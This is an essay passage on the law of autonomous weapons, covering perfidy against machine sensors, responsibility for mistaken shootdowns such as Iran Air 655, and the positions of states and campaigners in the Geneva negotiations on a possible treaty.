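It is unsettled whether using a false civilian code to deceive an autonomous weapon counts as perfidy. The traditional definition refers to the confidence of an adversary, and a computer that accepts the code has no confidence to betray. But it would be odd to forbid the same trick against a human operator and allow it against software. One answer is that the deception still exploits the people who programmed the software to accept civilian codes.

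Someone might also forge a track to make an enemy's weapon shoot down a civilian aircraft. There would be a strong case for blaming the forger most, but the defender would still have a duty to take precautions, especially if the trick was already known.

### Who answers for a mistaken shot?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including through a machine, but holding it responsible doesn't always produce an admission of fault. After USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

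Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. A commander who uses a weapon after repeated warnings that it attacks airliners may meet that standard, but an operator who believes a forged track for two seconds almost certainly doesn't. National military law can also punish negligence, which covers more of the cases between these extremes.

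The rule that holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes has a similar problem. Lawyers wrote it for human subordinates, and software can't commit a crime. Human Rights Watch has used this to argue that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. Horowitz would reply that the commander who authorised the weapon is accountable for using it. Both points can be true, because a military can always name a responsible commander, but a court may still find that the commander neither intended nor foresaw the mistake.

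The same gap exists when a person believes a false radar display, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. Autonomy widens it because fewer people decide on the particular target. Developers and testers may have caused the error months earlier, when they chose the criteria or left a type of decoy out of the tests, and few rules hold them responsible.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. At a conference in November 2026, they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States, Russia and some other states opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, while most states that have taken a position want one.

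The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. The UN General Assembly can vote instead. In December 2024, 166 states supported a resolution calling for further talks, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Such a vote shows the balance of opinion but doesn't oblige states to give up a weapon.

The negotiators' working description covers systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Read literally, it includes Phalanx in automatic mode. However, the description does not itself prohibit the systems it covers, and most proposals would allow defences that fire only at missiles and drones.

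| Position | Main proposal | Likely effect on a gun that fires only at missiles and drones |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | A binding treaty that bans weapons targeting people and requires meaningful human control over the rest | Allowed with enough human control |
| Red Cross (ICRC) | Binding bans on unpredictable weapons and those that target people, with limits on all others | Allowed within limits on place, time and target |
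| China | A ban on a narrow class of weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they are active | Outside the ban if it has an off switch |
| United States | Existing law plus national policies, with no binding treaty | Allowed |
| Russia | Existing law, with no binding treaty | Allowed |

The Red Cross proposes limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A cruise missile clearly qualifies. A small commercial drone is less clear, since the same model may carry a grenade or a camera. A fighter jet is also a military object, but it has a person inside. A treaty that exempted "missile defence" without further conditions would have covered the Patriot battery that mistook a jet for a missile.

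Campaigners have good reason to want binding rules, because each armed force can now change its own policy, as the American order to revise Directive 3000.09 shows. An armed force may also abandon voluntary limits if it believes a rival is moving faster. A treaty could also protect civilians in countries that have no say in another state's policy. The Red Cross adds that people can't reliably apply distinction and proportionality when they use a weapon whose effects they can't predict.

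The American government argues that existing law prohibits indiscriminate attacks and that careful use of autonomy might make some attacks more accurate. Russia also considers the existing laws of war sufficient. According to Horowitz, the United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because many existing guided weapons are not supervised that closely. This is a fair objection to a loose definition, but drafters could meet it by specifying limits on area, time and target instead.

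Military authors who favour wider use of autonomous weapons tend to start with the dangers of not using them. In Montgomery's fictional scenario, a destroyer waits for permission and is hit. Horowitz expects a war in the western Pacific in which jamming cuts the links between people and weapons, so a rule that required approval for every target would leave many weapons useless. Both arguments strongly support using autonomous weapons to defend against missiles and to attack warships far from civilians. They give much less support to weapons that search for people in a town, where the Red Cross and the campaigners want the strictest rules.

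Checking compliance would be difficult under any treaty. The same gun can require approval in one mode and fire by itself in another, and an inspector can't tell by looking at it which mode its crew will use in a war. Records of each engagement would help, but armed forces would be reluctant to share data that revealed how their sensors work. Limits on things an outsider can observe, such as where a state deploys a weapon, would be easier to verify than a required level of human judgement behind each shot.

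States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the veto, so a majority could agree on stricter terms. But the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one too.
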